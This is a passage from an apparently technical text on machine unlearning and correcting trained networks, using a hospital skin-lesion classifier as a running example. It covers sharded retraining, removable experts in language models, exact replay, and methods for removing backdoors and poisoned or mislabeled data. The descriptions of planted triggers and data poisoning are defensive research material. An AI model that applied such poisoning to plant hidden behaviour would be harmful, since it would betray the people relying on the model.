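The other networks never used the photograph, so the result is exact unlearning, equivalent to training a new set of networks on the remaining photographs. That set may be less accurate than a single network trained on all the remaining photographs. The voting rule must also not depend on the training data. Bourtoule and colleagues considered training another network to weight the votes, but it improved accuracy only modestly and could have needed retraining after a deletion.

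Suppose the hospital divides its 10,000 photographs into 20 shards of 500. To delete one photograph, the operator retrains one network on the other 499, which is about a twentieth of the work of full retraining. If she collects *K* randomly placed deletions and handles them together, the expected number of photographs to retrain on is

$$E[C]=N\Big(1-\big(1-\tfrac1S\big)^K\Big)-K$$

where *N* is the size of the collection and $(1-1/S)^K$ is the probability that a particular shard contains none of the *K* photographs.

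| Deletions | Shards affected, on average | Photographs to retrain on | Speed relative to full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 499 | 20 times |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2,257 | 4.4 times |
| 10 | 8.0 | 4,003 | 2.5 times |
| 20 | 12.8 | 6,395 | 1.6 times |
| 60 | 19.1 | 9,479 | 1.05 times |
| 120 | 19.96 | 9,859 | 1.00 times |

SISA would save almost no retraining time on the hospital's 120 mislabeled photographs, because nearly every shard would contain at least one. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that the saving disappears above about three deletion requests per shard. They were considering privacy requests, and cite evidence that these affect about one example in a million, a far smaller share than the hospital's mislabeled photographs.

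Handling the 120 deletions one at a time would require retraining on about 59,500 photographs in total. That is a twentieth of the work of 120 full retrainings, but six times the work of a single retraining after the reviewers have found all the errors.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) explains that the guarantee also assumes that deletion requests don't depend on the trained model, but an auditor's requests often do. If she deletes photographs that the network for shard 7 has memorized, most of them will come from shard 7, leaving it smaller than it would usually be if the remaining photographs were randomly divided again. The edited networks therefore no longer have the same distribution as retrained ones. The paper obtains guarantees for such requests by drawing each shard independently. The same photograph can then be in several shards, so deleting it may require retraining several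 networks.

### Saved checkpoints

SISA reduces the work further by dividing each shard into *R* slices. Training starts with the first slice, continues with the first two, and so on until it uses the whole shard. The program saves the weights before it adds each slice. To delete a photograph from slice *r*, the operator goes back to the weights saved before that slice and repeats the remaining steps. If every step makes the same number of passes through its data, the share of the shard's training she has to repeat is

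$$1-\frac{r(r-1)}{R(R+1)}$$

With 50 slices, the share of a shard's training that must be repeated is 100% if the photograph is in the first slice, 76% if it is in the 25th and 4% if it is in the last. The average for a randomly placed photograph is 67%, so slicing makes a random deletion at most 1.5 times as fast. The operator also has to erase the checkpoints saved after the photograph's slice was added, because the photograph influenced them. Storage is a small obstacle, since 20 shards with 50 slices each produce 1,000 sets of weights, which take up about 100 gigabytes for networks the size of ResNet-50.

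Shards and slices save much more retraining if the builder can guess which data may have to be removed. The photographs of a patient who is likely to withdraw can go in the last slice, although the network then makes only about four passes over them, compared with 100 without slicing. If an outside clinic has uploaded 300 doubtful photographs, a random division puts about 15 of them in every shard, and removing them means retraining all 20 networks. If they have a shard of their own, the operator can drop its network from the vote. However, a network trained on one clinic's photographs may learn the peculiarities of that clinic's camera. Bourtoule and colleagues also warn that grouping people by how likely they are to request deletion could make predictions less fair.

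### The accuracy lost by dividing the data

Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each. It was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for eight deletions from a set of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs. Accuracy fell by less than two points. On ImageNet, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions, and the share of images with the correct label among the top five guesses fell by 19.45 points.

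The main cause of the accuracy loss is the small number of examples per class in each shard. An ImageNet class has about 1,280 training images, which leaves about 64 for each of 20 networks. Using the mean of the networks' probabilities instead of counting votes recovered an average of 4.4 points of the lost accuracy. Even on the simpler tasks, accuracy dropped by more than five points with more than 20 shards.

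The hospital would have the same problem with rare diagnoses. Each network would be trained on about 50 malignant photographs. Only about nine of the 20 networks would get any of the 12 melanomas without dark pigment, and most of those would get just one. Even if all of these networks learned to recognize that cancer, the other networks would usually outvote them.

Pretraining on other data reduces the accuracy lost by splitting. When Bourtoule and colleagues started every network from ImageNet weights and split CIFAR-100 into ten shards, accuracy fell by about four points. As with any pretrained encoder, the guarantee of exact removal then covers only the data used after pretraining.

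### Modules that an owner can withdraw

Instead of training complete networks separately, a builder can attach a module for each source to a shared network. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FLEXOLMO*, did this for language models. Their model, FlexOlmo, is a mixture of experts. Each of its layers contains several small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. If *x* is the vector for a token, the output is

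$$y=\sum_{i\in\text{Top}k}\text{softmax}(r_i\cdot x)\,M_i(x)$$

where $M_i$ is expert *i* and $r_i$ is its row in the router. The *k* experts whose rows match the token best process it, and the softmax function turns their scores into weights.

The developers first train a public model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner receives a copy and adds a second expert, which starts as a duplicate of the public one. The owner then trains only the new expert and its router row on private text. Because every owner trains alongside the same frozen public expert, the developers can combine the new experts without joint training. When an owner leaves, the developers delete that owner's expert and its router row.

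Shi and colleagues simulated seven data owners, each with one collection: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics or Reddit posts. After combining the experts, they could also tune the router on public documents that resemble the owners' data. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Task | Public model alone | All experts, router not tuned | All experts, router tuned |
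|---|---|---|---|
| Writing news | 76.0 | 78.2 | 80.7 |
| Writing poems | 47.8 | 60.1 | 62.2 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 52.1 | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 18.6 | 17.2 |
| Average over all task groups | 42.4 | 51.3 | 52.4 |

Removing the news expert lowered the full model's score for writing news but hardly changed its scores on unrelated tasks. The public model already scores 76.0 on news, so most of that ability probably doesn't depend on the news owner's data. The mathematics owner contributes much more. If all seven owners left, only the public model would remain, with an average score of 42.4.

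Removal deletes all the weights trained directly on the owner's text. But if the developers tuned the router, they adjusted the rows of all the experts together and used the departing owner's data to choose some of the tuning documents. To remove the owner's influence on the router, they have to repeat the tuning without the owner or use the untuned router, which scores 1.1 points lower on average.

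Removing a source's expert also leaves any copies of its text in other data. A classifier separated the simulated news and creative-writing collections from the public text in the same web crawl. If a blog post quotes a news article and the classifier left the post in the public set, the public expert has learned that passage and keeps it after the news expert is removed. The developers also can't recall copies of an expert that other people have already saved.

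Checking whether a model can still reproduce removed text is an unreliable test of removal. Shi and colleagues gave models the beginnings of 10,000 mathematics documents and counted how many they completed almost word for word. The mathematics expert alone completed 1.6%, and FlexOlmo with that expert completed 0.7%. A public model that wasn't trained on the mathematics data still completed 0.1%, so a few completions after a data owner leaves wouldn't prove that the removal had failed.

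FlexOlmo can easily remove a whole collection, but not a single document. To remove one bad article from the news collection, the owner has to retrain that collection's expert, which took 50 billion tokens in these experiments. Ordinary mixture-of-experts models can't separate collections by expert. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* that the data to be forgotten activated several experts in models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose training had not tied experts to sources.

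### Millions of sources in one network

Using one expert per source becomes impractical with millions of sources. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, has the same limit because each source needs its own set of units. During training, it masks the weight updates so that data from a chosen source change only the part of the network assigned to that source. The operator can later delete that part. If sources are kept entirely apart, the units assigned to one source can't learn from another source's data.

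*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) lets sources share units in different combinations. In the paper's largest test, the feedforward part of each layer has 500 hidden units that are always active, called the backbone, and a pool of 8,000 extra units, called sinks. Each source switches on 100 sinks. A random-number generator seeded with the source's name chooses them, so the same name always gives the same sinks.

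Whether a fact ends up in the sinks or the backbone isn't specified in training, but depends on how many articles contain it. Suppose only one article reports a certain date. Training on that article updates both its sinks and the backbone to store the date, but every other article also changes the backbone, while only a few change any particular sink. The sinks therefore learn the date first. Once the network predicts it correctly, training stops pushing the backbone to store it, and later articles tend to overwrite any trace of it there. Facts that appear in many articles accumulate in the backbone.

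Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on Wikipedia and treated each of about six million articles as a source. To forget an article, they switched off its sinks and switched on those of the most similar other article. They tested knowledge of a fact with a fill-in-the-blank question *q* and the truth ratio

$$\text{TR}=\frac{P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\tilde a\in A}P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

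Here $\hat a$ is the correct answer, *A* is a set of plausible wrong answers, and the exponents adjust for answer length. A ratio above 1 means the model favors the correct answer.

After the switch, the ratio fell almost to zero for most facts found in only one article, but hardly changed for facts that several articles reported. The results closely matched those of a model retrained without the target articles, including on facts that the retrained model could still infer from related text. Two other methods, which trained the finished network to forget the article, damaged related knowledge about as fast as they damaged the target knowledge.

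In a second test, Ghosal and colleagues treated the seven Harry Potter books as one source among about 5,000. With the books' sinks turned off, the model predicted the text of the books about as badly as a model that had never seen them. Both models learned at about the same rate when trained further on part of the books. A network that had been trained to forget the books recovered within ten training steps. The method didn't measurably reduce general ability. The Wikipedia model averaged 56.0% on four standard tests, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary network of the same size.

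The removal is approximate, because every source also updates the backbone, the attention layers and the word vectors, and its influence on them may remain. In tests on a quarter of Wikipedia, the gap between switching off an article and retraining without it widened slightly as the articles' subsets overlapped more. Ghosal and colleagues did not test models much larger than a billion weights.

Switching off the sinks also leaves their weights in the file, and anyone who has the file and the article's name can work out the subset and switch it back on. The operator could instead permanently set the weights to zero, which the experiments did not test, but each sink is shared by about 75,000 articles on average. Zeroing one article's sinks would take at least one sink per layer from about 72% of the other articles, and doing this for 55 articles would destroy half the pool.

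Removing sources would probably not remove faults that recur across them. If the hospital treated each photograph as a source, the model would learn the same rule from all 50 photographs with a blue square, and that rule would tend to accumulate in the backbone. The rule would more likely stay in one clinic's sinks if that clinic had uploaded all 50 and the hospital treated the clinic as the source. If photographs from many clinics showed rulers, the model's reliance on rulers would stay in the backbone.

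### Searchable text and exact replay

SILO, a language model from 2023, keeps legally risky text in a searchable datastore instead of training on it, and looks up relevant passages when it makes a prediction. Deleting a passage removes its influence exactly, for the same reason that deleting a row from a visual memory does, provided that the weights never learned from the passage and no other copy remains. The operator can delete a single document without having defined sources in advance, but has to store and search the text for as long as the model is in use, whereas data owners in FlexOlmo never have to hand over their text.

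An operator can also leave the network undivided and record its training precisely enough to repeat it without certain examples. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) logs which examples are in each small batch, along with the random seed, the learning rate and the timing of the weight updates. To delete examples, the program returns to a checkpoint from before their first use and repeats the rest of the training. It replaces each deleted example with a dummy of zero weight, so the order and grouping of the others don't change.

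Abdullah X deleted a random 5% of the examples used to fine-tune the language model Pythia 2.8B, then replayed the training without them. The replay reproduced all 2,775,208,960 weights of a separate run without those examples, bit for bit. It took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training, so it saved almost no time.

Training has to restart from a checkpoint saved before the first deleted example was used. If *m* deleted examples are randomly placed in a single pass, the program has to repeat about *m*/(*m* + 1) of the training on average, even if a checkpoint was saved immediately before the first of them. That is 50% for one deletion, 95% for 20 and 99% for the hospital's 120. If training makes many passes, every example appears in the first one, so the program has to repeat nearly all of the training to delete even one photograph.

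"Exact" also has a narrower meaning here than in SISA, because the replay matches one particular training run instead of a distribution. In tests on a smaller model, deleting the examples and regrouping the rest always gave different weights from the replay, although both methods used the same remaining data and are legitimate ways to train without the deleted examples. The replay also covers only logged training, which in these experiments was further training of existing models on a single processor. The models therefore kept everything they had learned earlier.

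### Choosing the sources

| Method | Smallest unit that can be removed | Work needed | Is the removal exact? | Measured cost of separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISA | One example | Retrain its shard | Yes, except for any pretraining | Under 2 points on two simple tasks, 19 on ImageNet's top-five measure |
| FlexOlmo | One owner's collection | Delete its expert | Yes, with an untuned router and no copies elsewhere | 3.7 points below joint training on all the data |
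| Natively unlearnable model | One source defined before training | Switch off its sinks | No | None found with a billion weights |
| Exact replay | One example | Repeat up to the whole run | Yes, for one recorded run | None from splitting, since the network stays whole |

The figure for FlexOlmo comes from a version with four collections, which averaged 47.8. A model trained jointly on all the data, with twice the computation, averaged 51.5. A joint model trained with the same computation as FlexOlmo, on half the data, scored 46.3. However, FlexOlmo takes more computation to run because it uses four experts for each token.

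Each source should be the smallest group of data that someone is likely to want removed as a whole. For tampering by an outside clinic, that group is the clinic's uploads, and for privacy, it is one patient's photographs. Accidental labeling errors are scattered, so nobody can group them in advance. Methods that rely on predefined sources are therefore a poor fit for the 120 known errors, and a memory with one row per photograph handles them much better. Ghosal and colleagues describe requests that don't match a predefined source as an open problem.

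Sources can also overlap, for example when a patient has visited two clinics or the same lesion appears in two uploads. Before dividing the data, the builder should search for near-duplicates and put every photograph of one patient in the same shard. If the clinics train separate modules, she can't group the photographs this way, so she needs an index of which modules contain each patient's photographs. When a patient withdraws, each of those modules has to be retrained. In a natively unlearnable model, information from both clinics may end up in the backbone, where switching off either source would not remove it.

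### How an outsider could check a removal

A model's answers can't show whether a removal was exact. In one test, Abdullah X replayed the training without 400 question-and-answer pairs about invented authors. The new model scored almost the same on those questions as the original, perhaps because the original had learned little about them. The weights can't prove that a record was never used either, so an outsider has to check the procedure that produced them.

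With SISA, the hospital could give an inspector hashes of the shard lists, training logs and finished networks before any deletion. After a deletion in one shard, she checks that the hashes of the other 19 networks haven't changed. She then looks through the affected shard's remaining photographs, retrains its network from the log and compares the result with the hospital's. If the weights are identical, the declared photographs alone are enough to produce them. She needs the same kind of processor and the same software as the hospital, because small rounding differences would change the weights.

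She has to receive the hashes in advance. Abdullah X warns that hashes don't protect against an operator who controls both a file and its recorded hash. They also don't cover backups or old checkpoints that the hospital has kept elsewhere.

FlexOlmo is harder to check because the remaining owners keep their data private. An inspector can confirm that an expert is gone and that the others haven't changed, but she can't repeat the other experts' training to rule out copies of the withdrawn text in their data. For a natively unlearnable model, she can confirm that the sinks are off, but she needs a model retrained without the source to look for traces in the backbone.

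The log can cause a privacy problem because it still lists the identifiers of deleted examples. If the identifiers are patient numbers, the hospital should replace them with codes before training and keep the key separate from the log.

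## Making the same corrections in a network with distributed storage

An auditor often has to work with an ordinary network trained as a whole, with no entries to delete and no shards to retrain. She still needs to remove the examples she knows are bad and change what the network learned from them. Both tasks require changing weights that every photograph helped to set, whereas in a visual memory each is an edit to a row.

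### When only part of the bad data is known

Tests of unlearning usually supply a complete list of the examples to forget, as MUNKEY's comparison with methods for finished networks did. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) studied the more realistic case in which a developer has found only some of the corrupted data. Corrective unlearning aims to make the network give correct labels to the kind of input that the bad data affected, while keeping it accurate on everything else. It doesn't have to hide that the bad examples were in the training set, so the auditor can keep them and use them in the repair.

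Goel and colleagues first tested a backdoor. They added a small white patch to 1% of the training images (500 of 50,000 in CIFAR-10) and changed those images' labels to a single class. Retraining from scratch without the known poisoned images did not remove the backdoor, even when 80% of them were known. In CIFAR-10, that leaves 100 poisoned images, or 0.2% of the training data. They saw similar trends when they poisoned only 0.2% of the data from the start, which suggests that 100 images are enough for the network to learn the trigger.

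In their second test, they swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs in CIFAR-10. None of the methods they tried, including retraining, could repair both kinds of damage from a partial list. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) likewise describes existing methods as degrading rapidly at discovery rates below 80%.

A complete list of the bad examples doesn't guarantee success either. *MUBox* (2025) gave several unlearning methods every poisoned image and found that the results varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. One method kept its test accuracy when it had to remove 2,500 flipped labels, but not when it had to remove 5,000.

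### How regular the corruption is

The damage that undiscovered examples do depends on how much they have in common. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, therefore compare unlearning tasks along two dimensions, the discovery rate and the regularity of the corruption. They propose measuring regularity by how well a network can predict a bad example's label from the other bad examples:

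$$C(x,y)=\mathbb E_n\,\mathbb E_{D}\Big[P\big(f(x;\,D\setminus\{(x,y)\})=y\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is a corrupted image with the bad label *y*, *D* is a random set of *n* corrupted examples, and $f(x;D)$ is the prediction of a network trained on *D*. A blue square that always appears with the label "benign" scores high, because a network trained on a few tampered photographs can predict the label of the next one. The score is low for random wrong labels, which can't be predicted from one another.

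If the auditor misses ten photographs with a blue square and retrains, the network can learn the rule from those ten and apply it to every new lesion with a square. The retrained network may also memorize ten random labeling errors that she misses in a collection with many classes, but the harm is mostly limited to those ten images. So as the share of bad examples she finds falls, retraining fails more suddenly when the corruption follows a pattern than when it is random.

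Swapping labels between two classes is an intermediate case. The hospital's labeling errors most resemble it, because with only two labels, every error changes "malignant" to "benign" or the reverse.

### Weakening the weights that carry the poison

In the tests by Goel and colleagues, one method removed the white-patch backdoor with only 10% of the poisoned images known. This was selective synaptic dampening, which Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup had introduced shortly before. It shrinks the weights that matter much more to the known bad examples than to the training data as a whole:

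$$\theta_i'=\begin{cases}\min\big(\lambda F_i/F_i^{f},\,1\big)\,\theta_i & \text{if } F_i^{f}>\alpha F_i\\ \theta_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The importance $F_i$ of weight $\theta_i$ is the average squared derivative of the loss with respect to that weight over all the training data, and $F_i^{f}$ is the same average over the known bad examples. The constant $\alpha$ determines which weights the method changes, and $\lambda$ determines how strongly it changes them. With $\alpha=10$ and $\lambda=1$, a weight that is 20 times as important to the bad examples as to the training data as a whole keeps 5% of its value, while one that is five times as important stays the same.

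Dampening doesn't train on the remaining data, so the network can't relearn the trigger from the poisoned examples hidden there. But nothing repairs the accidental damage to other predictions, and overall test accuracy fell substantially. Dampening also failed completely on the swapped cat and dog labels, because the weights that matter for mislabeled cats are much the same as those for other cats.

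Squaring the derivatives makes the importance estimate sensitive to outliers. An image whose derivative is ten times the usual size counts as much as 100 ordinary images. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) introduces an outlier-resistant version that changes more and more weights until the network stops giving the known poisoned images their bad labels. This works as a stopping signal because a trigger tends to lose its effect suddenly. The new version reduced accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the original method.

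*Subtract the Corruption* (2025) describes a method that requires neither the original training data nor a list of bad examples. The auditor trains the network further on a substitute set with deliberately wrong labels, records how the weights change, and moves the original weights in the opposite direction. One experiment applied the method to a CLIP model that had been trained on CIFAR-100 without added errors. Many of the first 64 training images whose predictions moved away from their labels looked mislabeled or ambiguous, but the others were merely unusual. In the hospital's classifier, predictions for melanomas without dark pigment might be among the first to change.

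### Redirecting the corruption into units that can be removed

Schoepf and colleagues started from example-tied dropout, a training method that resembles exemplar storage. It divides each layer into shared units, which every image uses, and memorization units. Each image uses its own fixed, randomly chosen set of memorization units. Peculiarities of single images, such as random wrong labels, tend to collect in the memorization units, which the operator switches off after training. A backdoor survives because the shared units learn it, as in a natively unlearnable language model.

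Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM) creates a similar division in a finished network, in four steps:

1. It adds new units with random weights to the layers.
2. It trains the original part of the network to stop giving the known bad examples their bad labels. This step uses no other data, so undiscovered corruption can't return, but accuracy falls.
3. It trains the enlarged network on all the data, including the bad examples with their bad labels. All the known bad examples use the same selection of new units, and every other image uses its own random selection. Meanwhile, the method keeps pushing the original part away from the bad labels.
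4. It discards the new units.

In the third step, the clean images restore the accuracy of the original part. Because training discourages that part from relearning the corruption, the corruption is most easily stored in the shared selection of new units. In the main experiments, each image used 20% of the new units, so an undiscovered poisoned image also used about a fifth of the units assigned to the known poisoned images, and the rule it teaches can be stored there too.

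In one test, half of the poisoned images were known to be poisoned. Before the repair, the network gave nearly all the poisoned images the attacker's label. Afterwards, its original part did so for about 10%, the rate expected by chance with ten classes.

The main comparison used CIFAR-10 with 1,000 corrupted images. The table gives averages over ten discovery rates, from 10% to 100%, and three kinds of corruption: random wrong labels, labels swapped between two classes, and a backdoor. "Corrected" is the share of all corrupted training images, known and unknown, for which the network predicts the true label. The smaller network has half the capacity of the full one.

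| Method | Corrected, smaller network | Test accuracy, smaller network | Corrected, full network | Test accuracy, full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% | 65.4% | 91.3% |
| Negative preference optimization (step 2 alone) | 64.8% | 87.6% | 54.5% | 87.7% |
| Gradient ascent (increases the loss on known bad examples) | 64.0% | 87.0% | 52.0% | 85.9% |
| Retraining without the known bad examples | 53.6% | 90.5% | 44.1% | 91.5% |
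| Outlier-resistant dampening | 49.4% | 53.1% | 46.8% | 55.8% |
| SCRUB | 47.1% | 90.7% | 27.0% | 91.6% |
| No repair | 35.3% | 89.9% | 15.2% | 90.9% |

REM corrected the most images in both networks without lowering average test accuracy. Its advantage over retraining would be smaller if the auditor had found nearly all the corrupted images, since the averages include discovery rates as low as 10%. Repair also looks easier in the smaller network because that network memorizes fewer errors. The full network still misclassified about a third of the corrupted images after REM.

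Dampening's average accuracy is low because it destroyed much of the network when correcting random and swapped labels. It worked well on the backdoors it was designed for. An auditor who doesn't know how her data was corrupted could therefore seriously damage the network by choosing dampening.

When the wrong labels were random and half of them were known, REM corrected 75% to 77% of all the errors across three runs. On a set of larger photographs with only 100 corrupted images, REM corrected 76% on average and retraining corrected 66%. The gap was narrower on this set because there were fewer undiscovered examples from which the network could relearn the corruption.

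### A unit that seems to match the bad example

An auditor may find a hidden unit in the network that responds strongly to a mislabeled melanoma, and deleting that unit would be much simpler than any of these methods. In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) removed single units from two image networks, AlexNet and VGG-19, and measured the change in loss on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that the networks classified well.

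Kanda and colleagues found that deleting a typical unit from the first fully connected layer of AlexNet raised the loss by 0.05%. Removing more selective units tended to do less harm, and removing some of them slightly improved overall performance. When they compared categories for 597 of these units, deletion made the network worse at the category the unit responded to and better at the others. Selective units still had some use, since the best networks after larger deletions kept a mixture of selective and unselective units.

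Overall accuracy can hide damage to one category, and removing a group of units can make that damage severe. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They ranked the 512 units in its last convolutional layer by importance for recognizing ski resorts. The four most important responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

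| Units removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | Not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

These units responded to snow and trees, which occur in many scenes, so they are not stored photographs of ski resorts. One unit in the same layer responded to airplanes in general, although the training labels did not include airplanes. Several concepts, including airplanes, also matched more than one unit.

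Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, found the same kind of duplication in a language model with 125 million weights and specially designed layers. One readable unit distinguished common words and punctuation, such as "the", from content words such as "Nintendo". Deleting its output changed the model's predictions by a negligible amount. Oskin then removed the feature from all the units in the layer at once. If *h* is the layer's output and *u* is a vector of length 1 that points in the feature's direction, the edited output is

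$$h'=h-(h\cdot u)\,u$$

Removing one feature's direction increased the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction. For a feature that marks sentence boundaries, the factor was 228. If 100 units carry a feature equally, deleting one unit removes only 1% of the signal, while removing the direction removes all of it. The experiment covers two features in one small and unusual language model, so the factors may be quite different in an image classifier.

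In the hospital, the auditor should first check which other photographs activate the unit. If it responds to irregular borders, it will be active for hundreds of correctly labeled melanomas, and deleting it could make the network miss more of them. She should then measure the effect of deletion separately for each diagnosis. If nothing changes, she can't conclude that the photograph no longer influences the network, because other units may carry the same information. Removing a direction has a more noticeable effect, but it also affects every photograph with the feature that direction represents, and there may be no direction specific to one photograph.

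### Changing one direction in one layer

A backdoor or a confound is a feature that many training examples share, so editing a direction is a suitable way to correct it. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) use rank-one editing for this in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*. They treat a layer's weight matrix *W* as a memory that turns an input feature vector, the key, into an output vector, the value. All these keys share the same weights, unlike keys stored in separate key-value slots.

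The auditor needs one corrupted image and a clean copy, such as a lesion with and without a blue square. The features of the corrupted image supply the key $k^*$, and the layer's output for the clean copy supplies the value $v^*$. The program then looks for a vector $\Lambda$ that brings the layer's output for $k^*$ as close as possible to $v^*$:

$$W'=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top},\qquad C=KK^{\top}$$

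The columns of *K* are keys from the training data, so *C* records which features tend to occur together. For any other key *k*, the edit changes the output by $\Lambda\,(k^{*\top}C^{-1}k)$. If the number in brackets is zero, the output does not change. The correction therefore mainly affects inputs that resemble the corrupted one after discounting features that are common throughout the data.

Earlier methods usually edited the last feature layer. Yang and colleagues instead estimate which layer contributes most to the difference between the two predictions, edit that layer, and then estimate again. They stop when the predictions are close enough or accuracy has fallen too far. The table shows their results for backdoors.

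| Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the backdoor | 93.7% | 99.9% | 69.1% | 87.2% |
| Fine-tuned on 20 clean copies | 91.6% | 13.2% | 68.4% | 21.9% |
| Last layer edited, 1 clean copy | 92.9% | 2.6% | 67.9% | 3.0% |
| Chosen layers edited, 1 clean copy | 93.7% | 1.3% | 66.8% | 1.6% |
| Chosen layers edited, 20 clean copies | 93.6% | 0.3% | 68.8% | 0.1% |

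An edit based on one pair of images nearly removed the backdoor but lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 2.3 points. When a network had learned triggers in several positions, an edit based on one position reduced the attack success rate at the other tested positions from nearly 100% to 9–10%.

The method also reduced reliance on irrelevant cues. On ISIC, the skin-lesion collection with colored patches in many benign images, the unedited network recognized 87.5% of benign lesions with a patch and 61.5% of those without one. Yang and colleagues made clean copies by covering the patches with skin from elsewhere in the picture. After editing with ten copies, the figures were 62.5% and 61.0%, and overall accuracy rose from 79% to 80%. Editing removed most of the advantage that patches gave but didn't improve recognition of benign lesions without them.

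For the hospital's backdoor, the original camera files would supply the clean copies. A ruler is harder to remove from a photo without altering the skin around it. The method can't correct an ordinary labeling error, because the picture itself is fine. Its clean copy would be identical, so the layer already gives the desired output.

### Comparison with exemplar-storing models

| Correction | Data needed | Computation | Collateral damage | Guarantee | Low discovery rate |
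|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete or relabel rows in a visual memory | The bad rows, and correct labels for relabeling | Almost none | Only images that retrieve an edited row | Exact if no shared part used the bad data | Unfound rows keep voting |
| Retrain an ordinary network | All the remaining data | A full training run | Little, apart from the loss of data | Exact for the examples removed | Regular corruption returns |
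| REM | Known bad examples and all the training data | Up to a quarter of the training passes in the tests | None on average in test accuracy | None | Best average result, but many errors remain |
| Outlier-resistant dampening | Known bad examples and weight importances for the full data | No retraining | 1.4% of accuracy for backdoors, severe for scattered errors | None | Works for backdoors |
| Rank-one editing | At least one corrupted image with a clean copy | Edits to selected layers | 0 to 2.3 points for backdoors | None | One pair can be enough for a shared cue |

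The visual memory is clearly better for correcting known, scattered errors, because the auditor can correct 120 labels without training and list every prediction that might change. An ordinary network can sometimes be easier to correct when the problem is a backdoor or a confound, because one edit can weaken a rule learned from hundreds of examples, while deleting rows from a memory removes only the examples the auditor has identified.

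If the auditor deletes 40 of the 50 photographs with a blue square, the other ten can still outvote the genuine melanomas when the memory gives equal votes to fewer than 20 neighbors.

She can try to find the rest using the 40 known photographs, but Goel and colleagues warn that this may be impossible when the known set is small, the images have many dimensions and the tampering is hard to detect. Their tests used at most 500 known poisoned images with 3,072 pixel values each.

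## Adding new data without damaging old knowledge

A hospital keeps photographing lesions after an audit, so its classifier has to keep learning. Training an ordinary neural network on the new photographs can damage what it learned from the old ones, including the auditor's corrections.

### Catastrophic interference

McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated the problem in 1989. As French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, they trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a one until it answered them all correctly, then trained it on the 17 sums that include a two. It got only 20% of the old sums right within five rounds of the new training, 1% after ten, and none after 15. People who learn a second list of word pairs forget the first list much more gradually. McCloskey and Cohen called the network's sudden loss catastrophic interference and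 attributed it to the single set of weights that all the sums share.

A network with two weights shows how this happens. Suppose a melanoma has the features (1, 1), and weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give it the correct score of 1. A new benign mole has the features (1, 0) and should score −1, but it scores 0.5. Training on the mole alone lowers the first weight to −1, and the melanoma's score falls to −0.5. In general, the smallest weight change that moves the new item's score by $\delta$ moves the old item's score by

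$$\Delta f(x_{old})=\delta\,\frac{x_{new}\cdot x_{old}}{\lVert x_{new}\rVert^2}$$

The damage increases with the overlap between the two items' features. The network can score both lesions correctly with weights of −1 and 2, and training on the two together would find those weights.

Correcting a label causes the same problem because it requires a small amount of new training. If the auditor relabels a photograph of a melanoma and trains the network on the new label, the training changes the score of every photograph with overlapping features.

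One remedy is to reduce the overlap. In ALCOVE, each hidden unit responds only to inputs near its exemplar, so French expects little interference when the units respond narrowly, and more when they respond widely. For example, suppose training adds a unit with a weight of −2 at distance 1 from an old lesion. The unit lowers the old lesion's score by 0.74 if its sensitivity is 1, and by 0.10 if its sensitivity is 3. But a narrow unit also does little to help classify new lesions at that distance.

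Another remedy is rehearsal, which mixes old examples with new ones during training. If the old examples are no longer available, engineers can feed random inputs to the old network and use its outputs as training targets, a technique Robins introduced in 1995. Rehearsing corrected photographs helps preserve the corrections, but a stored set of old examples may still contain the bad ones, and targets from an uncorrected network can pass on its errors.

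### Adding classes to a visual memory

Adding entries to a visual memory doesn't change any trained weights. Geirhos and colleagues expanded their ImageNet memory with photographs of 64 new classes from NINCO, a dataset designed not to overlap with ImageNet. Without any training, the memory correctly classified 86.4% to 87.5% of the new classes' test images, depending on the voting rule. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 83.6% to 83.5% under softmax voting and stayed the same to the nearest tenth of a point under every other rule.

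This test was favorable because a new entry can affect an old answer only by becoming one of the nearest neighbors, and entries from classes chosen to be different seldom do. If a hospital added a new kind of benign mole, the new entries would be much closer to its melanoma entries.

### Updating only a few slots

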